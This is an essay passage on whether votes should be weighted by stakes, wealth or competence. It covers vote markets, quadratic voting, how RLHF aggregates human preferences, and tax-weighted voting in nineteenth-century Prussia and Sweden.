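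Nobody knows the stakes exactly, so the formal theorem uses expected stakes. The political scientist Douglas Rae began this line of work in 1969, when he judged voting rules by the satisfaction voters could expect from them. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) finds the best weights for representatives who vote on behalf of countries or districts. *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) shows that when individuals choose between two options and their preferences are independent, total expected wellbeing is highest under a majority rule that weights each person's vote by their expected gain from winning.

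The theorem also covers people who care more about one answer than the other. Let a be what a person can expect to gain from a yes if they want yes, and b what they can expect to gain from a no if they want no. The person's weight is a + b, and yes should win if

sum of (a + b) over everyone voting yes > sum of b over all voters

When a and b are equal for every voter, this becomes an ordinary majority of the weights.

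Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed when the stakes are already known, because a stake is only the size of a person's interest and doesn't show which option they prefer. People who live beside a proposed airport clearly have a lot at stake, but some of them may want the jobs.

### One voter with a stake of 5

Suppose one voter has a stake of 5, four others have a stake of 1 each, and every voter is equally likely to want yes or no.

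With equal votes, a person's side wins if at least two of the other four agree with them. The chance of this is 11/16, and the chance of losing is 5/16. Each person can therefore expect to gain 11/16 − 5/16 = 3/8 of their stake. The stakes add up to 9, so the group can expect a total gain of 3.375.

With votes weighted by stake, the large voter always wins, because 5 is more than 4, and so always gains 5. The others get what they want half the time and gain nothing on average. The group's expected gain is 5, which means that equal votes lose 32.5% of what was possible. The loss depends on how unequal the stakes are:

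| Large voter's stake (the other four have 1 each) | Expected gain, weighted votes | Expected gain, equal votes | Share lost with equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 0% |
| 3 | 3.125 | 2.625 | 16% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.375 | 32.5% |
| 20 | 20 | 9 | 55% |

In *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, Azrieli (2015) proves that the loss from using equal votes instead of votes weighted by stakes never falls as stakes become more unequal. The proof assumes that all voters have the same chance of wanting yes, and that each cares as much about one answer as the other. The loss is greatest when one voter has nearly everything at stake. With 10,000 voters, equal votes would then lose about 99% of the possible gain. The loss is smaller when a landslide is likely, because equal and weighted votes then usually pick the same winner.

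But in the example, one person gets all of the larger total. The large voter's expected gain rises from 1.875 to 5, and each other voter's falls from 0.375 to zero. If all four oppose the large voter, they lose the vote and the group's net gain is only 1. Because a person with five-ninths of the total stake has all the voting power, the rule makes voting weight proportional to stake but not voting power.

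Barberà and Jackson find the same problem among countries. Suppose that three countries have populations of 1, 1 and 7, that everyone's preferences are independent, and that each representative follows the majority at home. The rule that maximizes total wellbeing lets the largest country decide everything. If the largest population is 3 instead of 7, however, the best rule gives each country one vote. The people of a larger country often disagree with one another, so their representative's vote is weaker evidence of what they want. By the same reasoning, an investment fund that votes on behalf of a million people should have less weight than their combined stakes would give it if those people are divided.

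### When fixed weights go wrong

Independence matters a great deal for voting by owners. A fixed weight reflects a person's average stake over many questions. Suppose an owner has a stake of 5 on every question, while four other people usually have stakes of 1. On the few questions where all four oppose the owner, such as whether to abolish the benefits they live on, each has a stake of 4. Weights based on average stakes would let the owner win these votes by 5 to 4, though the real stakes are 5 against 16. When people's votes are correlated with how much they care, Barberà and Jackson's result no longer supports fixed weights.

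The published version of Azrieli's *The price of 'one person, one vote'* gives a practical reason for equal votes. A constitution has to use the same rule for many decisions, and if nobody has systematically higher stakes, equal votes produce the most wellbeing. One person may care most about a new road and another about a school, but if these differences even out over time, neither should have extra votes.

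Equal voting also gives more influence to people with more at stake when they turn out at higher rates. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a 40% minority that cares a great deal and a 60% majority that cares little. If enough of the majority don't vote, the minority wins, as it would under stake-weighted voting. Turnout isn't a reliable measure of stakes, though, because poorer people vote less even when a decision matters greatly to them.

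### Does wealth measure stake?

Economists often measure how strongly someone prefers an outcome by how much they would pay for it, and Azrieli suggests reading his model this way. But willingness to pay also depends on how much money a person has.

Suppose a person's wellbeing is the natural logarithm of their wealth, w. This is a common way to represent the idea that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. A decision would improve the person's wellbeing by a small amount, b. The most they would pay for it is the sum m that would leave them no better or worse off:

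ln(w) − ln(w − m) = b

m = w(1 − e^(−b)) ≈ b × w

Willingness to pay is therefore roughly the benefit, b, multiplied by the person's wealth. If b is 0.001, an American with the median wealth of $68,998 would pay about $69. Someone 100 times richer would pay about $6,900 for the same benefit. A rule that weights votes by willingness to pay would give the richer person's vote 100 times as much weight.

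Here is how a person 100 times richer compares with the other under three kinds of decision:

| Effect of the decision on both people | Richer person's willingness to pay | Richer person's stake |
|---|---|---|
| The same improvement in wellbeing, for example from cleaner air | 100 times as much | The same |
| The same percentage change in wealth | 100 times as much | The same |
| The same change in dollars | The same | One hundredth as much |

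On these assumptions, the richer person doesn't have a larger stake in any of the three decisions. Equal votes are right for the first two, and the poorer person should have more votes on the third.

The tax example comes out differently once stakes are measured in wellbeing. Applying the same formula to income gives:

| Income before tax | Income after tax and transfers | Change in money | Change in wellbeing |
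|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | +12 | +0.79 |
| 20 | 28 | +8 | +0.34 |
| 30 | 34 | +4 | +0.13 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 106 | −44 | −0.35 |

The poorest person has more than twice as much at stake as the richest. With votes weighted by wellbeing, the tax passes by about 1.25 to 0.35, although it reduces the group's total money.

Whether weighting votes by wealth produces better decisions depends on how quickly money loses its value to people as they get richer. If an extra dollar did everyone the same amount of good, the dollars each person stood to gain or lose would be a perfect measure of their stake, and wealth-weighted voting would suit any decision that changed everybody's wealth by the same percentage. But $1,000 matters more to a pensioner without savings than to a billionaire. Quadratic voting, which charges people for extra votes to measure their stakes, has the same problem if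 they pay in money.

### Where ownership is a good guide

Ownership comes closest to measuring stakes when a company makes an ordinary investment. Suppose a company must decide whether to spend $100 million on a new factory or pay the money out to its shareholders. Someone who owns 30% of the shares will receive 30% of any profit and bear 30% of any loss. If each shareholder had one vote, a thousand people with one share each could risk money that belonged mostly to others.

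Even here, shares measure the money people have at stake, not their wellbeing. A loss that ruins an employee whose savings are all in company shares may barely affect a fund with a thousand other investments. And if the company closes a factory, workers who own no shares may lose more than any shareholder. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use shareholder voting as an everyday example of power in proportion to stakes, but also list the capitalist firm among the main places where people have too little power over decisions that affect them.

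For most public decisions, how much a person owns is a poor guide to how much they have at stake. Whatever they own, a wheelchair user has a large stake in whether public buildings have ramps, and a conscript in whether the country goes to war. A poor person can lose their health, freedom or life as easily as a rich one, although Rome gave wealthy citizens more voting power partly because they supposedly had more to lose.

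In an economy run by AI, the amount of money a person has at stake in a decision would be an even worse measure of how much it affects their wellbeing. Owners would pay nearly all the taxes and so have the most money at stake in the budget, but people without capital would depend on it for food and housing. If wellbeing is the natural logarithm of income, halving someone's income lowers their wellbeing by 0.69 whether they started with $20,000 or $20 million. An owner who lost a tenth of their income to a tax would therefore lose much less wellbeing than a person whose benefits were cut in half. People's stakes in a decision to release a dangerous AI system would depend even less on ownership, because its victims might hold no shares in the company that built it.

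### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that stakes matter for fairness as well as for total wellbeing. Their main argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Fair institutions give everyone's interests equal consideration.
2. Some decisions affect a few people much more than everyone else.
3. Equal votes would let people with little at stake overrule people with a great deal at stake.
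4. So power over a decision should be in proportion to people's stakes in it.

This principle helps explain several familiar practices. A town decides where to put its playground, though an equal vote for everyone would give the whole country, or even the whole world, a say. People choose their own religion because others have little at stake in the choice. When stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they usually are in national elections, the principle implies equal votes.

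Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle is a poor basis for giving rich people more votes. It defines stakes by how well a person's life goes, so neither money nor strong feelings are enough to give someone a larger stake. It also counts bribery, threats and manipulation as part of a person's power. Someone who gained informal influence in these ways should, in principle, have fewer formal votes to compensate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that nobody could calculate such an adjustment, and they would rather prevent the influence.

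The biggest difficulty is deciding who measures the stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that the measure should come from a theory of justice, but much of politics is disagreement about justice. A socialist and a libertarian would differ greatly on what a billionaire has at stake in a wealth tax, and whoever set the weights could decide the outcome before anyone voted. Angell and Huseby, who also defend weighting votes by how decisions affect people, have serious objections to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method and base their own weights on personal autonomy.

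### Extra votes for competence

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that educated people should have several votes. He thought nearly every adult should have at least one, since everyone has interests to protect. But a vote is also power over other people, so he thought it mattered how well a person used it. Mill argued that some people have better judgement than others and should have more influence, though not enough to let the educated class outvote everyone else. He thought wealth was a bad test of judgement because so much of it comes from luck.

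There is some mathematics behind Mill's idea. Suppose all voters want the same thing, such as the safer of two bridge designs, and differ only in how likely they are to pick it. If their mistakes are independent and the two designs are equally promising at the start, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is

ln(p / (1 − p))

A person who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a person who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One person with 90% accuracy should therefore outvote five people with 60% accuracy, but not six.

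The formula no longer works when people want different things. An economist may know better than a farm worker what a tariff will do to prices, but that doesn't make the economist a better judge of which of them should bear the cost. Brighouse and Fleurbaey object that expertise gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests, or a reason to care about them. Experts can have plenty of influence without extra votes by persuading other voters. AI could make extra votes even less necessary if every voter could ask the same well-informed system what a policy would do.

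### Equal votes as equal standing

Another defence of one person, one vote rests on equality rather than on the quality of decisions. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano notes that majority rule is anonymous and that giving some people several votes breaks this condition. May's theorem assumes anonymity without justifying it, but Christiano's wider argument gives a reason for it. He argues that everyone's interests matter equally, but that people disagree about what those interests are and what justice requires, and tend to judge in their own favour. A society therefore needs to make decisions in a way that everyone can see treats people as equals. Equal votes achieve this, while a person with fewer votes has reason to think that society takes their interests or judgement less seriously.

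In 2014, the philosopher Niko Kolodny gave a related argument about relationships between people. He argued that it is bad for some people to be the social inferiors of others. Laws are backed by force and people can rarely escape them, so a group with more say over the laws than another stands above that group, even if it governs well. People should therefore have an equal opportunity to influence the laws they live under.

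A lottery could also treat everyone as equals by giving nobody any influence, so equal standing alone doesn't explain why people should vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that equal power may show people very little respect. If the whole country votes on whether to flood a valley for a reservoir, each person who lives there has one vote like everyone else, and they may lose their homes to a majority that hardly cares. Rights and local government can partly protect them without giving them extra votes in national elections.

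Kolodny's reasons also help explain why unequal votes at a shareholders' meeting seem harmless. A small shareholder who dislikes the majority's decisions can sell their shares, and nobody has to obey the company outside work. The argument for equal votes would start to apply to AI companies if people could no longer avoid the companies' decisions.

### Whose preferences does an AI system learn?

Developers face the same weighting problem when they train an AI system on the judgements of many people. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of two answers they prefer. The developers fit a formula that predicts these choices, then train the system to produce answers that score highly on it. Each comparison therefore works like a vote on the system's objective.

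If every comparison of AI answers has the same weight, someone who makes 1,000 of them has 1,000 times the weight of someone who makes one. A developer could fix this by giving each person the same total weight, but the choices would still contain little information about how much each person has at stake. Suppose that, for medical questions, 60 people slightly prefer short answers, with a stake of 1 each, and 40 people with chronic illnesses need detailed ones, with a stake of 5 each. Short answers win by 60 to 40, although the total stake is 200 for detailed answers and 60 for short ones.

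In 2025 Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang compared the average benefit that users receive from a trained system with the best average that any system could give them. In the worst cases, standard training methods fell far short. They found a much better guarantee for a method that looks for a system whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons with any other system's answers. Even that method could not eliminate the loss, because choices between two answers reveal too little about how much people care.

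Some choices don't have to be collective. If only one user has a stake in whether a chatbot is formal or friendly, that user can decide, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey would recommend. In the medical example, the system could ask people how much detail they want. But rules about whether a system helps with weapons or political propaganda affect people who may never use it. Counting only users' preferences would give those people no weight.

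*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), an early book on the subject, proposed that AI systems should learn human values statistically because people cannot describe them adequately in rules. It also argued that developers should represent the interests of all future humans, who cannot compare answers today.

A developer needs a common scale to add up different people's values. One option is to score each person's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 1. This resembles one person, one vote and has the same weakness, since a choice that could save one person's life may count no more than another person's favourite colour scheme. Money is another possible scale, but the same benefit would again count about 100 times as much for a person 100 times richer. A company that trains its system to maximise revenue is using this scale, even if unintentionally.

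## What happens when votes can be bought?

A market for votes might give more votes to people with more at stake, without anyone having to measure the stakes. People who cared a lot about a decision would buy votes from people who cared little, and the prices they paid or accepted would show how much each of them had at stake.

Vote-buying is illegal in most democracies, but economists have modelled vote markets and tested them in the laboratory. In an ordinary market, where every vote has the same price, one person tends to end up deciding the outcome. Quadratic voting, where each extra vote costs more than the last, works much better in theory, though it still favours the rich if people pay in money.

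### The case for trading votes

Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, give an example with three voters and two options. Option M is worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary, while option E is worth 30 to Eve. M wins by two votes to one, although E is worth more in total. If Eve bought the other two votes for 13 each, all three would be better off, because Eve would pay 26 for something worth 30 to her, and Maud and Mary would each receive more than M was worth to them.

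But Eve needs only one more vote. She could buy Maud's for 11 and win, leaving Mary with nothing. A sale can therefore benefit the buyer and seller while harming someone who took no part in it. If E were worth only 15 to Eve, she would still gain by paying Maud 11, but the group would get an option worth 15 instead of one worth 22.

### Why one buyer ends up with a majority

For a long time economists could not say what price a market for votes would settle on, because no price makes supply equal demand. Once Eve has two votes, Mary's is worthless, so Mary would sell it for almost nothing. But if votes were free, Eve would want another. Casella and colleagues solved this by letting people choose at random between buying and selling, and by requiring supply to equal demand only on average.

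In a model by Casella and colleagues, an odd number of people, n, have one vote each. Each person is equally likely to want either option and doesn't know what the others want. They trade votes for money and then decide by majority. In the equilibrium the researchers found, everyone offers to sell except the two people who care most. Each of those two usually tries to buy (n − 1)/2 votes, enough for a majority when added to their own. If any trade takes place, one person ends up with a majority and decides alone.

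Nobody tries to buy just a few votes, because a vote has no value once someone else holds a majority. The market works like an auction for the right to decide, and the price depends mainly on the runner-up. Let s be what winning is worth to the person who cares second most, and p the price of a vote. If they buy a majority, they pay p(n − 1)/2 and always get their way. If they sell their vote, they receive p and get their way half the time, when the person in control happens to agree with them. They find these equally attractive when

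s − p(n − 1)/2 = s/2 + p

p = s/(n + 1)

(The price is slightly different if the top two people care almost equally.)

Votes become cheaper as the electorate grows. If 100 million people could vote and winning was worth $10 billion to the runner-up, each vote would cost about $100 and a majority about $5 billion. Most people would have a reason to sell, since one vote in 100 million almost never changes the result, but together they would give up control of the decision.

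Casella and colleagues proved that this equilibrium exists. In groups of more than three, they did not rule out other equilibria with trade.

### When the market does worse than equal votes

In the previous section's example, five people with equal votes each get their way 11/16 of the time. If one person buys control, that person always gets their way and the other four get their way half the time. The buyer's chance rises by 5/16 and everyone else's falls by 3/16. The group gains only if the buyer cares more than 2.4 times as much as the other four do on average.

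In a larger group, the buyer has to care even more for the market to do better than majority voting, because more people lose influence. With 501 voters, Casella and colleagues find that the person who cares most must have a stake at least 20 times the average. They prove that for any spread of stakes within fixed limits, the market does worse than majority voting once the group is large enough. If every stake between zero and some maximum is equally likely, the market does worse in a group of any size.

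### The market in the laboratory

In 2009 Casella and colleagues ran this market with 56 students at the California Institute of Technology, in four groups of five and four groups of nine. In each round a computer randomly assigned every student a preferred option, and students earned between 1 and 1,000 points if their option won. The number of points differed from student to student, and nobody knew anyone else's number or preferred option. Each student had one vote and a loan of 10,000 points. They had two minutes to trade votes by posting offers the whole group could see, and then the option with the most votes won. Each group played 20 rounds, with new point values every five rounds, and the students earned an average of $29.

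The groups of five produced these results:

| What winning was worth to the five students | Rounds in which one of the top two held a majority | Payoffs compared with equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| 31, 125, 282, 501, 753 | 100% | Slightly higher, not significant |
| 56, 226, 508, 903, 957 | 50% | Slightly higher, not significant |
| 177, 298, 404, 501, 753 | 60% | Significantly lower |
| 319, 537, 728, 903, 957 | 40% | Significantly lower |

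As the theory predicts, the market did relatively well when one student cared far more than most of the others, and badly when several cared a lot. The pattern was similar in groups of nine, where one of the four sets of values gave the market its only statistically significant win over equal votes.

One of the two keenest students gained a majority in 62.5% of rounds in groups of five, but in only 10% in groups of nine. The larger groups may have needed more time, since a buyer had two minutes to collect four votes instead of two. Votes were also expensive compared with the formula's prices, which were 84 or 151 in groups of five, depending on the values, and 50 or 90 in groups of nine. Prices fell as students gained experience, but the estimated long-run prices were still 117 to 242 in groups of five and 136 to 200 in groups of nine. Caution explains some of the high prices, because buying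 a majority removes the risk of losing, and very cautious people would pay up to twice the formula's price.

In half of the eight combinations of group size and values, payoffs were higher than the theory predicted, because fewer students gained control. This is a weak defence of vote markets, since control by one person became more common with practice. In the last five rounds, one of the top two held a majority 80% of the time in groups of five and 20% in groups of nine. All the students started with the same amount of money, so the experiment could not test the effects of unequal wealth.

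### How a minority wins half the time

The students did not know which option had more supporters, but voters in real elections often do. *Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2014) studies a market in which everyone knows whether they belong to the majority or the minority. The person on each side who cares most about the result tries to buy enough votes to decide it alone, and everyone else offers to sell. The majority's buyer has to buy votes from allies, who would otherwise sell them to the other side.

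In a large electorate, these two people almost always both try to buy votes, and each is equally likely to succeed. The minority's chance of winning therefore approaches one half, whether the minority is 40% of the voters or 10%. A minority can also have a high chance of winning in a small group. If all stakes up to some maximum are equally likely, a single dissenter among nine voters wins at least 33% of the time, although the dissenter winning is the better result for the group at most 11% of the time.

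If a minority makes up a share m of a large electorate and both sides care equally on average, majority voting satisfies a share 1 − m of the voters. The market satisfies half of them on average, so it produces 1/(2(1 − m)) as much wellbeing as majority voting. The loss is 25% when the minority is a third of the electorate and 41% when it is 15%. The market can do better than majority voting if the minority cares much more than the majority. But in later experiments that Casella and Turban describe, the minority won too often in every session, and the groups did worse than they would have without trade.

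In this model anyone can borrow as much as they like, so someone in the majority can always afford to bid. In an economy run by AI, most people might own very little, and perhaps none of them could bid against a rich owner. The owners' chance of winning could then be well above one half.

### How quadratic voting works

Quadratic voting replaces the market with a central office that charges a buyer more for each additional vote. A person who wants v votes pays v² in total, and the office shares the money equally among the other voters.

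| Votes | Total cost | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

The last vote costs 2v − 1, or about 2v. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, show why this price would lead people to reveal how much they care:

1. Let w be what getting their way is worth to a voter, and p the chance that one more vote changes the result. One more vote is then worth pw.
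2. The voter keeps buying until the next vote costs as much as it is worth, which happens when 2v = pw.
3. The voter therefore buys v = pw/2 votes.
4. If everyone sees the same chance p, a person who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes. The option with the larger total stake wins.

If p is 0.2 in the example of Maud, Mary and Eve, they buy 1, 1.2 and 3 votes, and E wins. If E is worth only 15 to Eve, she buys 1.5 votes and loses to the other two, who have 2.2. Quadratic voting picks the more valuable option both times. (With only three voters, they would not really see the same chance.)

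Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price reliably has this effect. If v votes cost v³, someone who cares nine times as much as another voter buys only three times as many votes. If they cost v to the power 1.5, that person buys 81 times as many. As the power approaches 1, every vote costs nearly the same and the voter who cares most takes control, as in an ordinary vote market. When the power is very high, everyone buys about one vote, as under one person, one vote.

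Shareholders pay nothing extra to vote, so they can use their votes even when they have little at stake. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) describes someone who owns 51% of a company and makes it overpay for another business they own. If the company overpays by $100 million, the owner gains $49 million overall, all of it from the other shareholders. Under quadratic voting, the owner would have to pay for the votes needed to approve the deal, and the other shareholders could buy votes against it.

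### The voter who buys the election

In practice, voters would not all see the same chance of changing the result. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) studied what rational voters would do when their stakes are independent and have an upper limit. If one side is likely to win, most people expect their votes to make little difference and buy very few. The election would then be cheap to buy, so a person on the losing side with an extremely high stake might buy enough votes to overturn the result alone.

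The possibility that one voter will buy enough votes to decide the result alone makes everyone else buy more votes, so doing this is worthwhile only for someone whose stake in the outcome is close to the upper limit. Lalley and Weyl prove that the chance of such a person existing is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters. In a very large electorate, quadratic voting almost always picks the option with the larger total stake.

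In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) considers voters who are unsure how popular each side is. The underdog's supporters tend to think the race is closer than others do, so they buy too many votes. In his examples, this never wasted more than 5% of the possible benefit. He relied on approximations, not full proofs, and was only about 75% confident in some of his results.

### Why payment in money favours the rich

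In these proofs, a voter's stake means what they would pay. As the previous section showed, a person who is 100 times richer would pay about 100 times as much for the same improvement in wellbeing, so they would buy 100 times as many votes. If the poorer person buys one vote for $1, the richer person buys 100 votes for $10,000.

Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, note that the rising price gives heavy spenders fewer votes per dollar. This limits the influence of the rich. If one person had 100 times another's wealth and both spent the same share of it, the richer one would have only ten times as many votes. But rich people can afford to spend a larger share on politics, and the theory predicts that they would. Refunds would do little to compensate poorer voters, since $10,000 shared among a million people is one cent each.

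Very large fortunes would also weaken the proof that quadratic voting works well in large electorates, because the proof assumes an upper limit on what anyone would pay. Weyl looks at cases without a limit, where the share of people willing to pay more than x falls in proportion to 1/xᵏ. A smaller k means more people willing to pay enormous sums. When one side is expected to win, his approximation implies that making the electorate 100 times larger reduces the waste to 10% of its original level if k is 3, but only to about 40% if k is 1.5. If AI concentrated wealth further, k would probably fall, and a single owner would be more likely to buy a result.

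### Equal budgets of credits

The usual answer to the wealth objection is to replace money with credits. Everyone receives the same number and cannot sell them or buy more. Casting n votes on a question uses n² credits, so a person with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one question, five on each of four, or one on each of 100. People give up influence over one decision to gain influence over another, and their wealth no longer affects how many votes they can cast.

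Equal credits also limit the power of a small group. Suppose 100 owners spend all their credits on stopping a wealth tax. This gives them 1,000 votes in total, and 501 other people could defeat them by spending four credits each to cast two votes each.

However, the credits must have some other use. If there is only one yes-or-no question and unspent credits expire, everyone should spend all 100 and cast ten votes, which is the same as one person, one vote. Whoever chooses the questions also gains power, because they could put several threats to the same group on the ballot and force its members to divide their credits. The blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* mentions that agenda-setting matters more under this system, though it focuses mainly on collusion.

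Giving everyone equal credits removes the advantage of wealth, but it doesn't give people power in proportion to their stakes. How people spend their credits shows which questions matter most to them, not how much they have at stake compared with others. A family that could lose its home, health care and income in three different votes has the same budget as someone who would barely notice any of the results. Lalley and Weyl avoid this problem by assuming that society considers the distribution of credits fair.

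### Where people have tried it

In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to choose priorities among 107 bills. Each member had 100 credits, and an equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes. The politicians were able to use the method, and it produced a clear ranking. But nobody knew how much each bill really mattered to each member, so there was no way to tell whether the ranking was better than one from ordinary votes.

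Laboratory experiments can test this, since the experimenters set each participant's stake. Lalley and Weyl report that participants in two such studies bought votes roughly in proportion to their stakes, and that the results were much closer to the best possible than under equal votes. They also report that quadratic voting improved on older methods of measuring opinion in surveys. But they advise against using it in politics or corporate governance without more experiments on a smaller scale.

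Optimism, a blockchain network, has used quadratic voting to distribute money. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examines four rounds in which selected voters rewarded projects that had already proved useful. The first round used quadratic voting, the second used the average of the voters' allocations, and the last two used versions of the median.

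People could manipulate the later methods too. If the average leaves out people who give a project nothing, opponents can lower the average by giving a tiny amount. When 20 people support a project, five opponents can cut its average by a fifth this way.

### Collusion and strategic voting

The rising price of votes limits a single buyer, but people who work together can buy the same number for less. One person pays 100 for ten votes, while ten people who buy one each pay only 10 in total. Yu and colleagues give the example of two voters in a funding round who each have 100 credits and favour different projects. If each spends everything on their own favourite, each project gets ten votes. If both split their credits equally between the two projects, each project gets about 14 votes, or √2 times as many. By the same reasoning, 100 people with 100 different favourites could get ten times as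 many votes for each project.

Georgescu and colleagues show that voters can trade even when they don't agree on everything. In this example, a negative number is a vote against an option:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A alone | 6 | 5 | −4 | 77 |
| Voter B alone | 10 | 1 | −1 | 102 |
| Voter A after the deal | 7 | 4 | −3 | 74 |
| Voter B after the deal | 9 | 2 | −2 | 89 |

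The totals for all three options stay the same, but A saves 3 credits and B saves 13, which they can use to gain more influence. Opponents can also agree not to cast votes that would cancel out. If five people cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes, the total is 3 and they spend 157 credits between them. They could reach the same total with 5 credits if one cast two votes, another cast one and the other three abstained.

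Weyl estimated that three to seven people could disrupt a state-wide vote in California by colluding, if votes were bought with money and nobody suspected them. This is the worst case, where the colluders are the people with the most extreme stakes on one side. If members could secretly break the agreement to save money, the group would need nearly 100 people. He thinks the authorities would probably notice a group that large, and that other voters would buy more votes in response to the threat.

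If every voter had 100 credits, seven colluders could cast only 70 votes, too few to decide an election in California. A larger group would have to find members and agree on trades. Georgescu and colleagues doubt that enough people could coordinate in a large election, but AI agents that negotiate for their users might make coordination much easier.

Quadratic voting also allows ordinary tactical voting. When there are several options, a person whose favourite has no chance may do better by giving more votes to their second choice. Plurality voting has the same weakness, but approval voting, in which people mark every option they find acceptable, does not.

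The most serious threat to equal credits is that people might sell their votes. A rich person could pay thousands of others to spend their credits as instructed, and each of them could supply just a few votes, because a voter's first votes use the fewest credits. The online discussion *quadratic voting and collusion* quotes a warning by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that the system would then become "one-dollar-one-vote". He argues that voters must be unable to prove how they voted, even if they want to, because a buyer has little reason to pay for a vote that nobody can check.

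## What happened where the law gave taxpayers votes in proportion to their taxes?

In nineteenth-century Prussia and Sweden, the law gave more votes to people who paid more tax. Prussia elected the lower house of its parliament this way from the middle of the century until the First World War. Swedish municipalities weighted votes by taxes from the 1860s until 1919. Parliamentary minutes and municipal accounts survive from both countries, so economists can study how people used their extra votes.

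### The three-class franchise in Prussia

Prussian men could vote from the age of 24 if they had paid tax in the previous year. Officials ranked each municipality's taxpayers by how much they paid. Those at the top who together paid a third of all direct taxes formed the first class. The voters who paid the next third formed the second class, and everyone else belonged to the third. Each class chose the same number of electors, and the electors of the whole constituency then met to choose its members of parliament.

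Becker and Hornung (2020), in *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise*, give the figures for a ward in Belgard, in the province of Pomerania. Its 164 voters paid 1,501 thalers in tax, so each class should have paid about 500. The real split was rougher, because officials could not divide one taxpayer between two classes:

| Class | Voters | Tax paid (thalers) | Share of the ward's electors | Share per voter |
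|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 601 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second | 2 | 402 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Third | 160 | 498 | 1/3 | 1/480 |

Four men chose two-thirds of the electors, and each of them had 80 times the voting weight of a man in the third class.

Voting weight followed taxes only loosely. The richest man in Belgard's third class paid 102 thalers, but his vote counted the same as those of the others in the class, who paid about 2.50 each. The man just above him on the tax list paid 189 thalers, less than twice as much, and his vote counted 80 times as much. In a ward in Schleiden, in the Rhineland, three men paid exactly 270 thalers each in 1861. Two of them made up the whole first class, while the other shared the second class with ten more people.

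In Prussia as a whole, fewer than 5% of voters were in the first class, and each had on average about 17.5 times as many votes as a third-class voter. The industrialist Alfred Krupp was the only first-class voter in his ward. A voter with rich neighbours, however, could end up in a lower class. In 1903 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, had to vote in the third class because residents of his ward paid the most tax in Berlin.

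Voters chose the electors by a show of hands, so an employer could watch how his workers voted. Many of the poorest stayed away. In Prussia's older provinces, 57% of the first class took part, compared with 44% of the second and 24% of the third.

### Why unequal districts elected liberals

Historians have usually seen this system as a tool of the Junkers, the landed nobility of eastern Prussia. Becker and Hornung tested that view on all 329 roll-call votes in the lower house between 1867 and 1903. They used a statistical method that places members close together if they often voted the same way, without any information about their parties or the subjects of the votes. Two scales, one from liberal to conservative and the other from secular to religious, were enough to classify 96% of individual votes correctly.

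Researchers measured vote inequality by dividing each class's third of the votes equally among its members and calculating a Gini coefficient. The Belgard ward would score 0.64. Whole constituencies were less unequal, with scores of about 0.47 at the 10th percentile and 0.58 at the 90th.

Members from constituencies with more unequal votes voted more liberally. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of vote inequality shifted a member's position by 19.7% towards the liberal end of the scale. An increase of one standard deviation in vote inequality went with a modest fall in conservatism, of 0.177 standard deviations. Unequal ownership of land made members more conservative, so the historians were right about the Junkers' own districts.

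Industry probably explains the difference. When Prussia adopted the system, it had few large factories, and the biggest taxpayers in many places were landowners. As industrialists grew richer, they paid a larger share of the taxes and pushed landowners out of the top classes. A handful of factory owners in one district could easily agree on a candidate who suited them. Becker and Hornung found that the link between unequal votes and liberal voting was stronger in constituencies with many large firms, but found no such link on the religious scale, where factory owners had no obvious common interest.

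Industrial districts might have elected liberals anyway, so Becker and Hornung controlled for industrial employment, town size, literacy, religion and other differences. They got similar results from a second test based on the size of the first class, which was somewhat accidental because it depended heavily on how much the richest local taxpayer paid. This test works only if the size of that class affected politics through votes alone, which is a strong assumption because a very rich man could influence his district in other ways.

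"Liberal" here mostly meant good for business. In five votes that Becker and Hornung examined closely, the liberal side wanted:

- free primary schools
- local selection of certain officials, whom the King would otherwise appoint
- private railways
- a larger tax deduction for income from shares
- a canal that landowners opposed because it would bring in cheap American grain

They estimate that one standard deviation more vote inequality would have turned two of the five decisions in the liberals' favour.

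Free schools and cheap grain helped workers too. But the study compares districts inside an unequal system, so it cannot show that Prussia had more liberal policies than it would have had under one person, one vote. The industrialists and landowners in the top classes disagreed about canals, but the Social Democrats, the party that wanted redistribution, had no seats in the Prussian lower house until 1908. They had held seats in the German national parliament, which men elected with equal votes, since 1871.

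### Swedish municipalities with one ruling taxpayer

Sweden used the same principle in local government and took it further. A law of 1862 gave a vote to every local taxpayer, including companies. A year later parliament made votes proportional to taxes, with no limit on the number of votes a taxpayer could have in the countryside, where about 80% of Swedes lived. Defenders of the system saw a municipality as a kind of joint-stock company, in which people who put in more money should have more say (Bengtsson 2021, *The Evolution of Popular Politics in Nineteenth Century Sweden*).

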